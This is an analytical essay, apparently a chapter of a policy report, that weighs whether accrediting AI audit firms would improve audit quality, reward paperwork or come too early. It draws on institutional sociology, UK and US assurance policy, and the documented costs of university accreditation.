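The lemons model shows what happens if customers can't judge audits. Evidence is still needed on whether they can, and on whether lenient auditors are driving out careful ones. The UK government's admission that the quality of AI assurance is unclear supports the claim that customers can't judge audits, although some large customers, such as insurers and governments, may have experts who can. There is less evidence that lenient auditors are driving out careful ones, which Desai illustrates with hypothetical cases.

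The case depends most heavily on accreditors being able to recognise good work when customers cannot. They have some advantages, since they employ specialists, see confidential files and can compare many auditors. If these advantages are enough, any mature accreditation system should show the following results, and universities offer a chance to check:

- Accreditors penalise weak institutions more often than strong ones, when someone other than the accreditor measures quality.
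- Institutions change how they work, and not only what they write, when they prepare for a review.
- Two review teams that examine the same institution usually reach the same verdict.
- Accreditors do better work when someone supervises them closely.

The case for accreditation would not be refuted if few auditors lost theirs, because the threat alone might keep standards up. Evidence that penalties had little to do with audit quality would be much more damaging, because the threat of removal gives nobody a reason to pay for good work if accreditors treat good and bad work alike.

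## The case that accreditation will reward paperwork

Sceptics expect accreditors to treat good and bad audits much alike, because an accreditor can see a firm's files far more easily than the quality of its work. Once firms notice this, they will put more of their effort into the files, even if nobody cheats. The argument comes mostly from sociologists who wrote about schools, hospitals and businesses decades before AI auditors existed.

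### Looking like a proper organisation

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that organisations adopt procedures partly because everybody expects a proper organisation to have them. The usual explanation is that departments, job titles and written procedures help an organisation coordinate its work, but Meyer and Rowan objected that people inside organisations often break the rules and leave decisions unimplemented. They call the expectations "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether the procedures work, though some may work perfectly well.

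Companies benefit from meeting expectations. A company with a safety department and No Smoking signs is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the signs. Economic analyses reassure investors even if nobody reads them, and if the plan fails, managers can cite them as evidence of prudence. An AI audit could be useful in the same way. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass under Connecticut's pilot can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so a pass may help a developer in court even if the audit was cursory.

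General rules often fit particular cases badly. A government curriculum may not suit the pupils in a given class, and a standard list of AI tests may not suit a given product. An organisation could refuse to follow such a rule, admit that it doesn't fit, or promise to reform, but each of these damages its standing. Meyer and Rowan argue that it will usually keep the rule on paper and let its staff do what the job seems to need, which they call decoupling. In their account, managers leave the work to professionals and avoid looking at it closely. Goals become vague, so that hospitals, for example, treat patients rather than cure them, and figures on results disappear.

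Meyer and Rowan name accrediting agencies among the outsiders that accept an organisation's credentials and vague goals "ceremonially at face value". A close inspection implies that someone may not be acting in good faith, and it can turn up problems that embarrass everyone involved. If this is right, an accreditor may prefer to read files even when it could inspect more closely.

Meyer and Rowan propose a theory, illustrate it with examples and end with hypotheses for others to test. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall, because people who feel trusted may work hard to make things run properly through informal means. Their theory explains how an audit firm's files could fail to match its work, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

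### Why audits drift towards procedures

In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, applies a similar argument to auditing itself. He attributes the spread of audits from finance into medicine, teaching, technology and the environment to political demands for accountability. An auditor can rarely observe directly whether a hospital treats patients well, but can check whether it has a system for reviewing treatment, because the system leaves records. Organisations then build more such systems and adopt more numerical measures so that auditors have something to check.

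Audits of "value for money" in public services were supposed to examine whether policies worked, but they tended to concentrate on costs and easily measured outputs, according to a case study of Power's research, posted on the website of REF, Britain's national assessment of university research.

AI auditing has already moved some way toward rewarding paperwork. Each body in the ISO/IEC 42001 chain of approval examines the procedures of the body below it, so each examination up the chain is a step further from the AI system itself, such as a hiring tool that may be wrongly rejecting applicants.

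On the day his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* came out, Power accepted in The Independent that organisations need outside checks, often very demanding ones, because fraud and waste tend to flourish without them. But he objected that Britain had extended a narrow idea of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, including public and face-to-face ones.

### How an AI audit firm would drift

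Put together, these ideas suggest how accreditation could make an AI audit firm worse:

1. The accreditor doesn't know how many faults the firm misses.
2. It can easily read the firm's procedures, checklists and reports.
3. It therefore gives most weight to these. Even Kalkar and colleagues, who want much more than a file check, recommend that approval should for now rest on expertise and documented quality management, because officials can verify those today.
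4. The firm learns what the accreditor rewards and moves hours there from testing.
5. At the next review the files are better. The accreditor concludes that its scheme is working, and may ask for more of the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client's fee pays for 100 hours of work, which the firm splits between testing the client's AI system and documenting the audit. Each 20 hours of testing halves the chance that a bad system passes. With *t* hours of testing:

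P(pass given bad) = (1/2)^(t/20)

Good systems always pass, and one system in five is bad. The accreditor awards one point for each hour of documenting.

| Hours testing | Hours documenting | File score | Bad systems that pass | Share of passes that are bad | Score if half of it depends on faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 6% | 1.5% | 57 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 13% | 3% | 64 |
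| 40 | 60 | 60 | 25% | 6% | 68 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 11% | 65 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 20% | 50 |

The firm starts with 80 hours of testing and a file score of 20. If accreditation requires a score of 60, the firm has to move 40 hours from testing to documentation. Its score triples, and a bad system becomes four times as likely to pass. The accreditor sees only the change in the score. If other firms' files improve too and the accreditor raises the required score to 80, a bad system will pass half the time.

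The firm could instead keep all its testing, add 40 hours of documentation and charge more. Accreditation would then make audits more expensive without making them worse. But buyers can't easily tell good audits from bad ones, which is the lemons problem that supporters want accreditation to solve. A firm that cut its testing could therefore undercut one that didn't, which would speed up the shift from testing to paperwork.

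The last column shows what happens if the accreditor can measure the share of faults a firm catches and bases half the score on it. A firm that cares only about its score then does best with about 36 hours of testing. It does best with no testing if faults caught decide only a fifth of the score, and with about 76 hours if they decide four-fifths. Adding a performance test that counts for only a small part of the score may therefore change very little. A separate minimum would work better. If the accreditor refused any firm that caught less than 75% of faults, a firm would need at least 40 hours of testing to be accredited, however good its files were.

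These results depend on the assumption that each extra hour of documentation earns another point. But there is a limit to how good real files can get, and a firm that reached it would have no reason to spend more time on them.

### Following the wrong rule faithfully

Watching the firm at work, as ANAB does, would help against policy-practice decoupling, where a firm ignores its own procedures. But the firm in the example may follow its files exactly, since they call for 60 hours of documenting and its staff spend that long on it.

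Bromley and Powell (2012) review earlier research in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* and argue that the gap between policy and practice has distracted attention from a more common and more serious gap between means and ends. Outsiders increasingly press organisations to do what their policies promise, but organisations can comply without anyone knowing whether the policies achieve their purpose. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to become more complex, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their main goals. An audit firm, for example, might open a compliance department, rewrite its audit manual every year and employ fewer testers.

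Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that an evaluator of AI systems may apply a method correctly even though the method can't support the conclusion. They want evidence of what each method can detect and under what conditions, and don't accept wide use or professional approval as a substitute. Without such evidence, an accreditor that enforces its standard more strictly may only get more auditors to use the same weak test.

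### Why approved firms would become alike

Walter Powell, a co-author of that review, had earlier studied why organisations copy one another. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, he had noticed colourfully dressed students going into the bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in muted business clothes. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, a reprint of their 1983 article), DiMaggio and Powell describe three processes of isomorphism, the sociological term for organisations in the same field becoming more similar.

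In the *coercive* process, organisations yield to pressure from those they depend on, so AI auditors that need accreditation will all write procedures for the same clauses. In the *mimetic* process, organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem successful, so a new audit firm may borrow its manual from one that has already passed. The *normative* process works through professions, whose members train together and pick up the same ideas of good work. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff already share social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk, which could create a "monoculture".

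This matters most when a customer wants a second opinion. Suppose three auditors each miss a quarter of serious faults. If their misses are independent, about 1.6% of faults get past all three (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). If all three use the same test and miss the same faults, 25% get past, and the second and third audits catch nothing new.

Similarity between audit firms makes findings easier to compare, and audits would improve if everyone copied the firm that catches the most faults. Sceptics have to show that firms will instead copy whoever has the most impressive files, which is likely when nobody knows which firm catches the most faults.

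Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, replies that researchers have paid too much attention to how organisations become alike, and that the same processes can also make them more different. Accreditation for specific skills, as in Singapore, might encourage AI auditors to specialise and so to test different things, although two firms with the same speciality could still miss the same problems.

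### "Audit washing"

Critics of AI auditing use the term "audit washing", after "greenwashing", for an audit that makes a developer look responsible while revealing little about its AI. Evaluators who see only what the developer chooses to show them are "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", according to a description that Kalkar and colleagues quote.

A meaningless audit leaves the AI system unchanged but can still do harm by persuading more people to buy it. Suppose one in five hiring tools is bad, and 30 of 100 employers would buy a tool without a seal. About six would get a bad one. If a meaningless seal raises the number of buyers to 60, about 12 would get a bad one.

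Kalkar and colleagues also warn that evaluation could become a commodity, "reduced to streamlined checklists" without scientific rigour or attention to the setting in which people use the AI. They reason that evaluation may become lucrative and that a checklist is cheap to repeat for many clients, but they have no data showing that evaluation has been reduced in this way. The warning carries some weight because they support independent verification, though they also work for organisations that might lose business to cheap checklist auditors. One of their remedies, having a standards body define approved testing methods and reporting templates, could make the problem worse. It would make reports easier to compare, but also easier to produce by filling in the blanks.

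"Audit washing" may often happen without anyone meaning to deceive, though the term suggests intent. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Accreditors who look only for dishonest audit firms will therefore miss some whose staff believe they are following the rules.

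### Where the argument could fail

The drift stops if someone can observe quality with little effort. Meyer and Rowan acknowledge that when outsiders can easily evaluate what an organisation produces, customers inspect the product and efficiency often decides who succeeds. They contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high-school graduates, who are harder to discredit.

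Like carmakers, AI auditors may be easier to compare by their results than universities are. An accreditor can give several auditors copies of the same AI system with the same planted fault and count how many find it, but it can't compare universities using identical students. Such tests are harder to design for risks that appear only after months of use, or for judgements about whether a developer's managers take safety seriously.

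Better tests would not necessarily end the problem, because organisations help decide how others judge them. Meyer and Rowan describe how American schools moved from fairly specific training, which outsiders judged by strict criteria of efficiency, to vaguely defined services, which outsiders judge by certification. AI auditors could make a similar move from claims that someone can check, such as "The tool rejects qualified women no more often than qualified men", to vague ones that are much safer for everyone who signs them, such as "The developer has a mature approach to fairness".

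Accreditors can also look beyond the files by watching audits, following up complaints, and comparing an auditor's reports with what later goes wrong. The sceptics' argument is weaker for a scheme that does these things often and uses the results in deciding who keeps accreditation.

One reply is that a procedure a firm adopts for show may later become real practice. The firm hires someone to write it, that person expects colleagues to follow it, and a client who has read it may complain when they don't. Preparing for accreditation can also change the work, as when ANAB's feedback led Schellman to adjust how it audited. A second reply draws on Crilly and colleagues' finding that some gaps between procedure and practice emerge without anyone intending them. A firm that never meant to ignore its procedures should be easier to correct than one that did.

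Organizations sometimes write policies to formalize what they already do. Vinit Desai (2026) studied the community-policing policies of a nationwide panel of police agencies. Agencies that used community-policing practices more often were more likely to write formal policies on them, so a policy was some evidence of what officers did. The link was weaker where agencies faced competing pressures. AI auditors have to satisfy clients, accreditors and several governments at once, so their policies may be weaker evidence of what they do.

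The other reply is that documentation is sometimes part of the audit itself. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their questions, methods and required evidence before testing starts, and to document and justify later changes. This makes it harder to run ten tests and report only the three that went well. They also want each conclusion linked to its evidence, which allows another evaluator to check it. In the 100-hour example, the first 20 hours of documenting might well be worth more than another 20 hours of testing.

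One way to judge whether a document is useful is to ask whether it would look different if the AI system were bad. A log of the attacks a tester tried and how the system responded would look different, but a policy committing the audit firm to rigorous testing would be the same for every client.

### What to expect if the sceptics are right

University accreditation has had decades in which to drift. If the sceptics are right, its record should show the following:

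- Universities employ more people to prepare for reviews, and their documents come to resemble one another.
- Files get better from one review to the next, while outside measures of teaching and learning hardly move.
- Accreditors penalise universities mainly for problems that show up in a file, and weak teaching seldom costs a university its accreditation.
- Accreditors add requirements after each scandal and rarely drop any.

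Supporters and critics of accreditation both expect universities to write more when they prepare for a review, and some of that writing may be useful, so heavy paperwork alone would not show which side is right. They disagree about whether teaching also improves, and whether universities with poor teaching are more likely to lose their accreditation.

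## The case for waiting, or for other tools

Some people think AI auditing has too few settled methods for anyone to say who is good at it. Supporters and sceptics of accreditation both assume that an accreditor would have something to judge auditors against. Of those who doubt this, some want governments to wait until better methods exist. Others would rather use tools that need no approved auditors, such as government testing or lawsuits.

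### Britain's choice to start with people

In September 2025 the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance.

| Route | Who or what receives approval | Main benefit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual | Firms can show that they employ qualified people | Needs training and qualifications that barely exist; nobody has settled where the profession begins and ends |
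| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms' audits become more consistent | Slow and costly; firms combine methods differently for each client |
| Accreditation | A firm | Credibility, and easier access to foreign markets | Firms' services vary too much for general requirements; few standards exist to accredit against |

The government preferred the first route "in the near term" and judged the market too immature for the other two. It warned that the second could imply a false consensus. Certifying a process also makes it harder to change, which is a drawback while best practice is still changing. Cybersecurity offers a discouraging precedent, because certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

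But certifying people runs into the same problem, because someone has to decide what a competent person should be able to do. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI auditing, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that auditors need to understand technology, law and risk management. They disagreed about what auditors should do, and some objected to using the word "audit" loosely. One said the practices for evaluating AI agents and those for existing generative models were "80% non-overlapping". An evaluator who earned a certificate on chatbots might therefore have to relearn most of the job to test agents.

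People can learn a new method without waiting for a committee to rewrite a standard, which is a fair reason to start by certifying individual auditors. But a certificate held by a person provides less evidence about any particular audit. Groves and colleagues add that experienced auditors may not bother to get certified, so a certificate could become a sign of inexperience.

The government accepted that even a regulated professional body might be premature, and planned a consortium to prepare for one. The consortium started work in June 2026 under BCS, the computing body that had already called for registration. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* names UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (Britain's measurement institute) among the founding members. The consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information auditors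 need from developers in its first year. It will also make recommendations on standards and on the future of the profession, including whether to certify or register people.

The code, the framework and the list were still "underway" in late September 2026, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group. None of the first-year tasks is to find out which audit methods detect faults. The National Physical Laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement comes closer, since its job is to develop better measurement for AI assurance. Waiting will help only if someone studies which audit methods detect faults in the meantime.

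### How unsettled the methods are

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews research on system-integration audits, which examine how an AI model works with the data, software and people around it. A diagnostic model might do well in the laboratory but fail in a hospital because patient records reach it in the wrong format or doctors misread its advice. Aerospace has had audits of this kind since the 1960s. Independent auditors follow a set standard and test the whole system.

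Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on such audits. About two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, from accuracy to trust. More than half never used the word "auditor". Some studies were also unclear about what they had tested. One was described as an audit of systems that classify melanomas but measured only the models' performance.

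An accreditor would struggle to turn this literature into requirements. But the literature may make practice look more chaotic than it is, because the review drew mainly on academic databases, and researchers have more to gain from proposing a method than from applying someone else's. Davis and colleagues also excluded the ISO and IEEE standards themselves and searched in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. The interviewees in *Going pro?* thought methods were reasonably well established for older, predictive AI, such as tools that score job applicants. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for those tools than for general-purpose models and agents.

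Even an established method can be a poor one. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits use the "impact ratio", which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A tool that picked applicants at random would score very well, since it would select men and women at about the same rate, but it would be useless for hiring. An accreditor could easily check whether auditors calculate the ratio correctly. Several of the interviewees considered the law an inadequate proxy for the risks, though some saw it as a useful first step.

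### Why the method has to come first

Kalkar and colleagues distinguish between using a method well and having a method that works. Accreditation can improve only the first, so even perfect accreditation will make little difference until better tests exist. In a hypothetical case, one system in five is bad, good systems always pass, and the test catches 30% of bad systems when experts run it but 15% when unskilled auditors do. If every auditor is unskilled, 17.5% of the systems that pass are bad. Replacing them all with experts lowers that figure to 14.9%, while a new test that caught 90% of bad systems would lower it to 2.4%.

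Other fields ask for evidence about the method as well as the person. Kalkar and colleagues cite forensic science, where "scientific foundation reviews" examine how well the evidence supports a technique and what its limits are. The US Food and Drug Administration wants data showing that a testing procedure suits its purpose. The US nuclear regulator's guidance covers the validity of computer models of reactor accidents, including how their predictions compare with experimental results.

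Little evidence of this kind exists for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found limited evidence that current approaches to AI assurance are effective in the public sector, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

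### Tools that need no accredited auditors

Governments could test AI systems themselves. A government evaluator has no client to please, can compare developers with one another, and may have the power to act on what it finds. The FDA works roughly like this. Drug companies run the trials and pay fees towards the review, but the agency decides whether a drug is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute already researches and tests advanced AI, though its focus on security leaves out most ordinary products, such as hiring tools. Government evaluators would need valid tests as much as private ones do, and political pressure or low public salaries could weaken them.

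Legal liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause and lets them decide how to prevent it. Nobody has to agree on an audit method in advance, because a developer that expects to pay has good reason to look for precautions that work. But victims have to discover the harm and prove its cause. Suppose a fault would do $2 million of damage and cost $500,000 to fix. A developer certain to pay for the damage would fix it. If victims won compensation only one time in ten, the expected bill would be $200,000, and the developer would save money by leaving the fault alone. Liability should work better for a robot that injures someone than for a hiring tool, because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason. It also works badly for disasters that would cost more than the developer owns.

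Approving auditors could weaken liability. Connecticut's pilot may do this through the help it gives in court. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the federal discussion draft of June 2026 would go further by protecting licensed auditors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. An auditor that was only careless would then risk little beyond its licence and reputation.

An insurer that covers harm from AI loses money when it relies on a bad audit, so it has a stronger reason than most accreditors to learn which auditors are good. Over the years, its claims records would also show what the auditors had missed. But new kinds of AI have few past claims to learn from, and a fault in one popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. techUK reports that insurers already consider assurance when they decide what to cover. If they cannot judge the audits themselves, they may ask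 for an accredited auditor, and insurance will then depend on accreditation instead of replacing it.

Outside researchers can audit AI without anyone's approval if they can get the information. One audit in Davis and colleagues' review scored three British police forces on what they disclosed about trials of facial recognition. A company's internal data is harder to get. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, offers a model for providing access. Researchers who want data from a very large platform must show that their request is necessary and proportionate to their project, and the platform can propose suitable alternative data. They need approval for the project, but no general licence to audit. Opening access to many researchers with different methods would make it less likely that everyone missed the same fault. However, researchers study what interests them, so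 a hospital that wants to know about a particular product may find that nobody has examined it.

These tools can also work alongside approved auditors. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated independent verification organizations (IVOs) combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. These ratings are opinions, since hardly anyone has yet tried either arrangement.

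### What waiting would cost

Companies are already buying audits. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire auditors, and one of them, Anthropic, has also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Investors ask for evidence of assurance before investing, according to techUK, and buyers increasingly write AI governance into their contracts. In a British survey cited by Groves and colleagues, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they go on sale.

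Early habits may be hard to change. Developers and auditors are now working out how much an auditor can see, how long an audit takes and who may publish the results. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication have already begun. An accreditor that started work in five years would face firms that had reasons to resist new rules, because they would already have established manuals, trained staff and satisfied clients.

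The same argument can support waiting, because accreditation that starts too early may turn a bad habit into a requirement. The people interviewed for *Going pro?* were split. Some thought that even imperfect standards would create momentum, while others feared that poor ones would reduce assurance to symbolic compliance. Whether to wait probably depends on the rule. Nobody needs more research to know that auditors should not own shares in their clients or let clients suppress bad findings, so delaying those rules has little benefit. Locking in the list of approved tests now would be much riskier.

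Groves and colleagues argue that missing evidence "should not delay efforts" to use assurance. Those efforts can go ahead without accreditation, because companies can commission audits and publish what they learn before any government decides which auditors to approve. UKAS calls AI assurance "uncharted territory" and wants people to experiment and learn from failures as well as successes. Its own pilot was such an experiment, but someone has to check whether the auditors' findings were correct before a pilot can show which methods work.

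### Approval in stages

Kalkar and colleagues propose a middle course. The approving body would start by checking auditors' expertise and quality management, and would approve each auditor only for named kinds of work. An auditor approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be approved to assess cybersecurity. Research bodies would study which methods work, and as methods were validated, auditors would have to use them to be approved. Where no reliable method existed, auditors would have to disclose that. They could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information.

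The plan avoids both indefinite delay and a premature list of tests. Its weakness is that the first stage relies most on files, and the later stages depend on research that needs funding. Without that research, the first stage would become permanent, and firms that had passed it would have little reason to ask for a harder one. To guard against this, every early approval could expire on a fixed date unless the auditor met the next stage's requirements. Ohio's bill has a weaker safeguard that would let the state revoke a licence if the auditor's methods became obsolete.

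### Where the three views part

The three views differ on five questions. The history of university accreditation is relevant to the first four, and the answer to the fifth determines how far that history applies to AI auditors.

| Question | Accreditation will improve audits | Accreditation will reward paperwork | Accreditation is premature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does paperwork displace the work? | Seldom, and good records improve an audit | Yes, because accreditors see files more easily than results | Probably, while nobody knows which tests deserve the time |
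| Does practice change? | Yes, auditors become more careful | Mostly on paper, or in ways that catch no more faults | Perhaps, but towards unproven methods |
| Do accreditors catch bad performers? | Often enough to deter the rest | Mainly those with bad files | Only where someone can measure bad work |
| Does it help to supervise the accreditors? | Yes, they become stricter and more consistent | It adds another layer of files | Not until the supervisor knows what good work looks like |
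| Does AI differ from higher education? | Yes, because several auditors can test the same system | Less than it seems, because auditors can retreat into vague claims | Yes, because methods go out of date much faster |

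## The paperwork of university accreditation and how universities learn to pass

Estimates of what accreditation costs a university range from about $33,000 a year to about $9 million, mostly because researchers counted different things. The burden's size matters because sceptics expect paperwork to displace other work, and a small amount of paperwork cannot displace much.

### What English universities spent

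By the late 1990s, English universities answered to several public bodies. The Quality Assurance Agency (QAA) sent reviewers to inspect teaching subject by subject, a separate exercise graded research, and funders wanted bids, plans and statistics. In 2000, the consultancy PA Consulting put the cost to universities at about £250 million a year. The consultants thought the regime "poor value for money", according to Times Higher Education's *Overhaul decreed for a wasteful system* (2000).

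The consultants reached the figure by studying two large universities, Leeds and Leeds Metropolitan, and scaling up. A breakdown in Hansard (2001), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows that they could measure little of it. Staff time they could attribute to particular tasks came to £45 million to £50 million. Administrative support and information systems made up £100 million, and unrecorded staff time another £100 million. The consultants also listed stress and uncertainty as costs but could not put a price on them.

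A minister told Parliament that QAA reviews cost universities about £45 million (Hansard, 2001). The funding council for English universities paid the QAA £5.6 million for subject reviews in 1999–2000 (Hansard, 2000). If the £45 million is an annual figure, universities spent roughly eight times as much on being reviewed as the council paid for the reviews.

Campbell and Boxall (2004), in *Better accountability revisited*, repeated the exercise for PA at two universities in Leicester. They estimated the cost at £211 million, a fall of about 25% after allowing for higher wages. But they measured only £42 million of this. For much of the rest, they inferred falls of 20% or more from what staff told them about better systems. According to Wired-GOV, PA's third study found a further fall of 21% between 2004 and 2008.

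By 2004 England was replacing subject reviews with audits of each university's own quality system. One audit cost a university about £180,000, or £30,000 a year over a six-year cycle. Campbell and Boxall also heard that the total effort had not fallen, because universities were now running the internal checks that outside reviewers expected to see.

### What American universities spent

For his 2012 doctoral dissertation, Paul Woolston surveyed colleges accredited by three of the six regional accreditors. A full accreditation cycle of seven to ten years cost them an average of $327,254, including staff time, according to an Inside Higher Ed article by the heads of two accrediting bodies. Only 44% of respondents thought the cost was justified, Higher Ed Dive reported.

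In *The Cost of Accreditation for Small, Private Institutions of Higher Education*, Moats (2020) looked more closely at two small colleges. She collected estimates of the hours each person spent on accreditation over four years and priced them with salary data. The cost was $409,037 at the larger college and $162,662 at the smaller one, about 0.13% of the operating budget in both cases. The hours are rough because, at the smaller college, one administrator who had not been on the accreditation team filled in the figures for all 31 people who had.

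The Medical College of Wisconsin spent $219,542 on a single accreditation self-study in the mid-1990s, according to *The costs versus the perceived benefits of an LCME institutional self-study* (Simpson, Golden and colleagues, 1998), which calculated the figure from questionnaires. All but $12,158 was staff time. The 131 committee members rated the self-study moderately useful and saw only a medium chance that anyone would act on the problems they had found.

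Florida's 12 public universities told the state that their costs were much higher. According to the Florida Board of Governors' *Regional Accrediting Agencies* (2022), together they paid their accreditor $220,000 to $250,000 a year in fees and spent another $11 million to $13 million a year on staff, software, consultants and visits. Fees were about 2% of the total.

The largest totals come from *The Cost of Federal Regulatory Compliance in Higher Education* (2015), a study of 13 institutions by Vanderbilt University and the Boston Consulting Group. It drew on about 600 interviews and a survey of 3,500 people. At the median institution, regional accreditation, which covers the whole university, cost 0.5% of spending outside research. Accreditation of individual programmes, such as law, cost another 0.6%. The study estimated that, across all of American higher education, regional accreditation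 cost $3.4 billion a year and programme accreditation $3.1 billion. Vanderbilt University's *Assessment estimates cost of federal regulation compliance at Vanderbilt* put the university's own cost for both kinds at about $9 million in 2013–14.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost per institution |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and Boxall | One audit of a university's quality system every six years | £30,000 a year |
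| Woolston, in Inside Higher Ed | Renewing accreditation every seven to ten years | $33,000 to $47,000 a year |
| Moats | Four years up to and including the visit, at two small colleges | $41,000 and $102,000 a year |
| Simpson and colleagues | One medical school's self-study | $220,000 over 18 months |
| Florida Board of Governors | Fees and all university spending on regional accreditation | About $1 million a year |
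| Vanderbilt University | Regional accreditation and accreditation of programmes | About $9 million a year |

Some of the differences come from size, since Vanderbilt is far larger than the two colleges Moats studied, and some come from choices that no accreditor imposed. The college with the higher costs assigned 48 people to the work because it wanted the whole campus involved, while the other left most of the writing to one person.

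Some of the figures look doubtful. According to the accreditors' heads, an earlier report to the US Senate said that Vanderbilt's College of Arts and Science spent more than 5,000 hours and about $2.92 million a year on its regional accreditor. That would be nearly $600 an hour, so the dollar figure either covers much more than those hours or is wrong.

Newer estimates are scarce. The U.S. accreditation rules of 2026 may produce some, because the U.S. Department of Education listed a lighter regulatory burden among their aims. About 70% of the university presidents who answered an American Council on Education survey did not expect the changes to help them spend less on accreditation, according to Blake (2026), in *Will Trump's Accreditation Revamp Force Campus Changes?* One reason, the Florida figures suggest, is that nearly all of a university's spending on accreditation is internal. Moving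 to a cheaper accreditor saves on fees, but the Florida Board of Governors expected a change of accreditor to make little difference to internal spending.

### What accreditation adds

A university with no accreditor would still review its courses and monitor its results, so only the additional cost of accreditation matters to the sceptics' argument.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department would spend 60 hours a year reviewing its courses without accreditation and spends a total of 100 with it. Accreditation then adds 40 hours, of which 10 go into a more careful review and 30 into the paperwork of writing it up for the accreditor.

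The Vanderbilt researchers would have reported 100. They counted work even if the institution would have done it without regulation, and their list includes setting objectives for degree programmes and using the results to improve them. Campbell and Boxall aimed for something closer to 30. They asked universities for costs they would not otherwise have incurred, pressed them for evidence, and tried to subtract anything that had also improved management. The weakness of this approach is that staff have to estimate what they would have done without the requirements, and those who dislike the requirements may overestimate how much work they add.

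The heads of the two accreditors accused the Vanderbilt study of this confusion. One of the accreditors, which covers the American South, surveyed university leaders, who attributed about a third of the cost to accreditation's own requirements and two-thirds to improvements their institutions needed anyway. If that share holds for the $3.4 billion for regional accreditation, the requirements themselves would cost about $1.1 billion. But the accreditor was surveying universities whose accreditation it decides, so the true share may be higher.

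Even the gross figures are small next to a university's budget. The median institution in the Vanderbilt study spent about 1% of its non-research budget on accreditation of both kinds, whereas the audit firm in the earlier invented example moved 40 of its 100 hours from testing to documentation. If accreditation took only about 1% of an AI auditor's budget, it would have little effect on how much testing the auditor could do. However, a firm with ten employees cannot spread the work as widely as a university can. The Vanderbilt study found that compliance with federal rules outside research took up to 8% of non-research spending at small institutions and about 2% at large ones.

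### Who pays

Accreditors themselves spend little. *Getting What We Pay for on Quality Assurance* (Flores, 2017) reports that the 12 main American accreditors together spent $75 million in 2013 and had 391 employees for nearly 7,000 campuses. Unpaid reviewers outnumbered employees 18 to one. Fees are still modest. The Higher Learning Commission's *Dues and Fees Schedule* lists $8,150 plus expenses for a new applicant's full evaluation.

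The accreditors' heads describe a 40-member team that spent four days reviewing a Florida school district. They valued the work at more than $400,000 at consultants' rates, while the accreditor charged $4,000 plus travel. They offer this as proof that accreditation is good value. It was good value for the district, but the reviewers were unpaid, so they or their employers gave up the time.

Administrators accounted for 63% of the staff cost of accreditation at both colleges that Moats studied, partly because their salaries are higher. Professors accounted for 17% at one and 25% at the other. English universities were also moving the work from academics to central offices when Campbell and Boxall visited. At the research universities in the Vanderbilt study, academics who reported no research compliance spent about 4% of their time on federal requirements, mostly on accreditation. The Chronicle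 of Higher Education's *The Search for Vanderbilt's Elusive Red-Tape Study* (2015) reports that Vanderbilt acknowledged that the government reimburses up to 20% of the compliance costs the university had identified.

Singapore charges AI testing firms nothing to apply for accreditation, but if auditors' costs resemble universities', the fee was never the main expense.

### Learning what reviewers reward

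From 1995 to 2001, reviewers in England assessed university teaching subject by subject, giving a score from 1 to 4 on each of six aspects, such as curriculum design and student support. Newspapers turned the totals, out of 24, into league tables. Average scores rose in the later rounds, and most departments ended up within a few points of the maximum.

Teaching may have improved, but departments also had several years to learn what reviewers liked, from colleagues who had been through a review or served on a panel. The scores cannot separate these explanations, because each round covered different subjects and reviewers rarely scored the same department twice. Either way, with so many scores crowded near the top, a student who saw 22 for one department and 23 for another learned very little about either.

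Jethro Newton's *Feeding the Beast or Improving Quality?* (2000) examines how academics at one British institution responded to such a system. Newton found that the institution's quality procedures did more to satisfy outside demands than to improve teaching. The "beast" of the title is the demand for reports. Staff adapted the procedures rather than fully obeying or refusing them, and treated some of the work as ritual. A study of one institution cannot show how common this was, but Campbell and Boxall also list "game playing" over quality assessments among the costs they could not measure.

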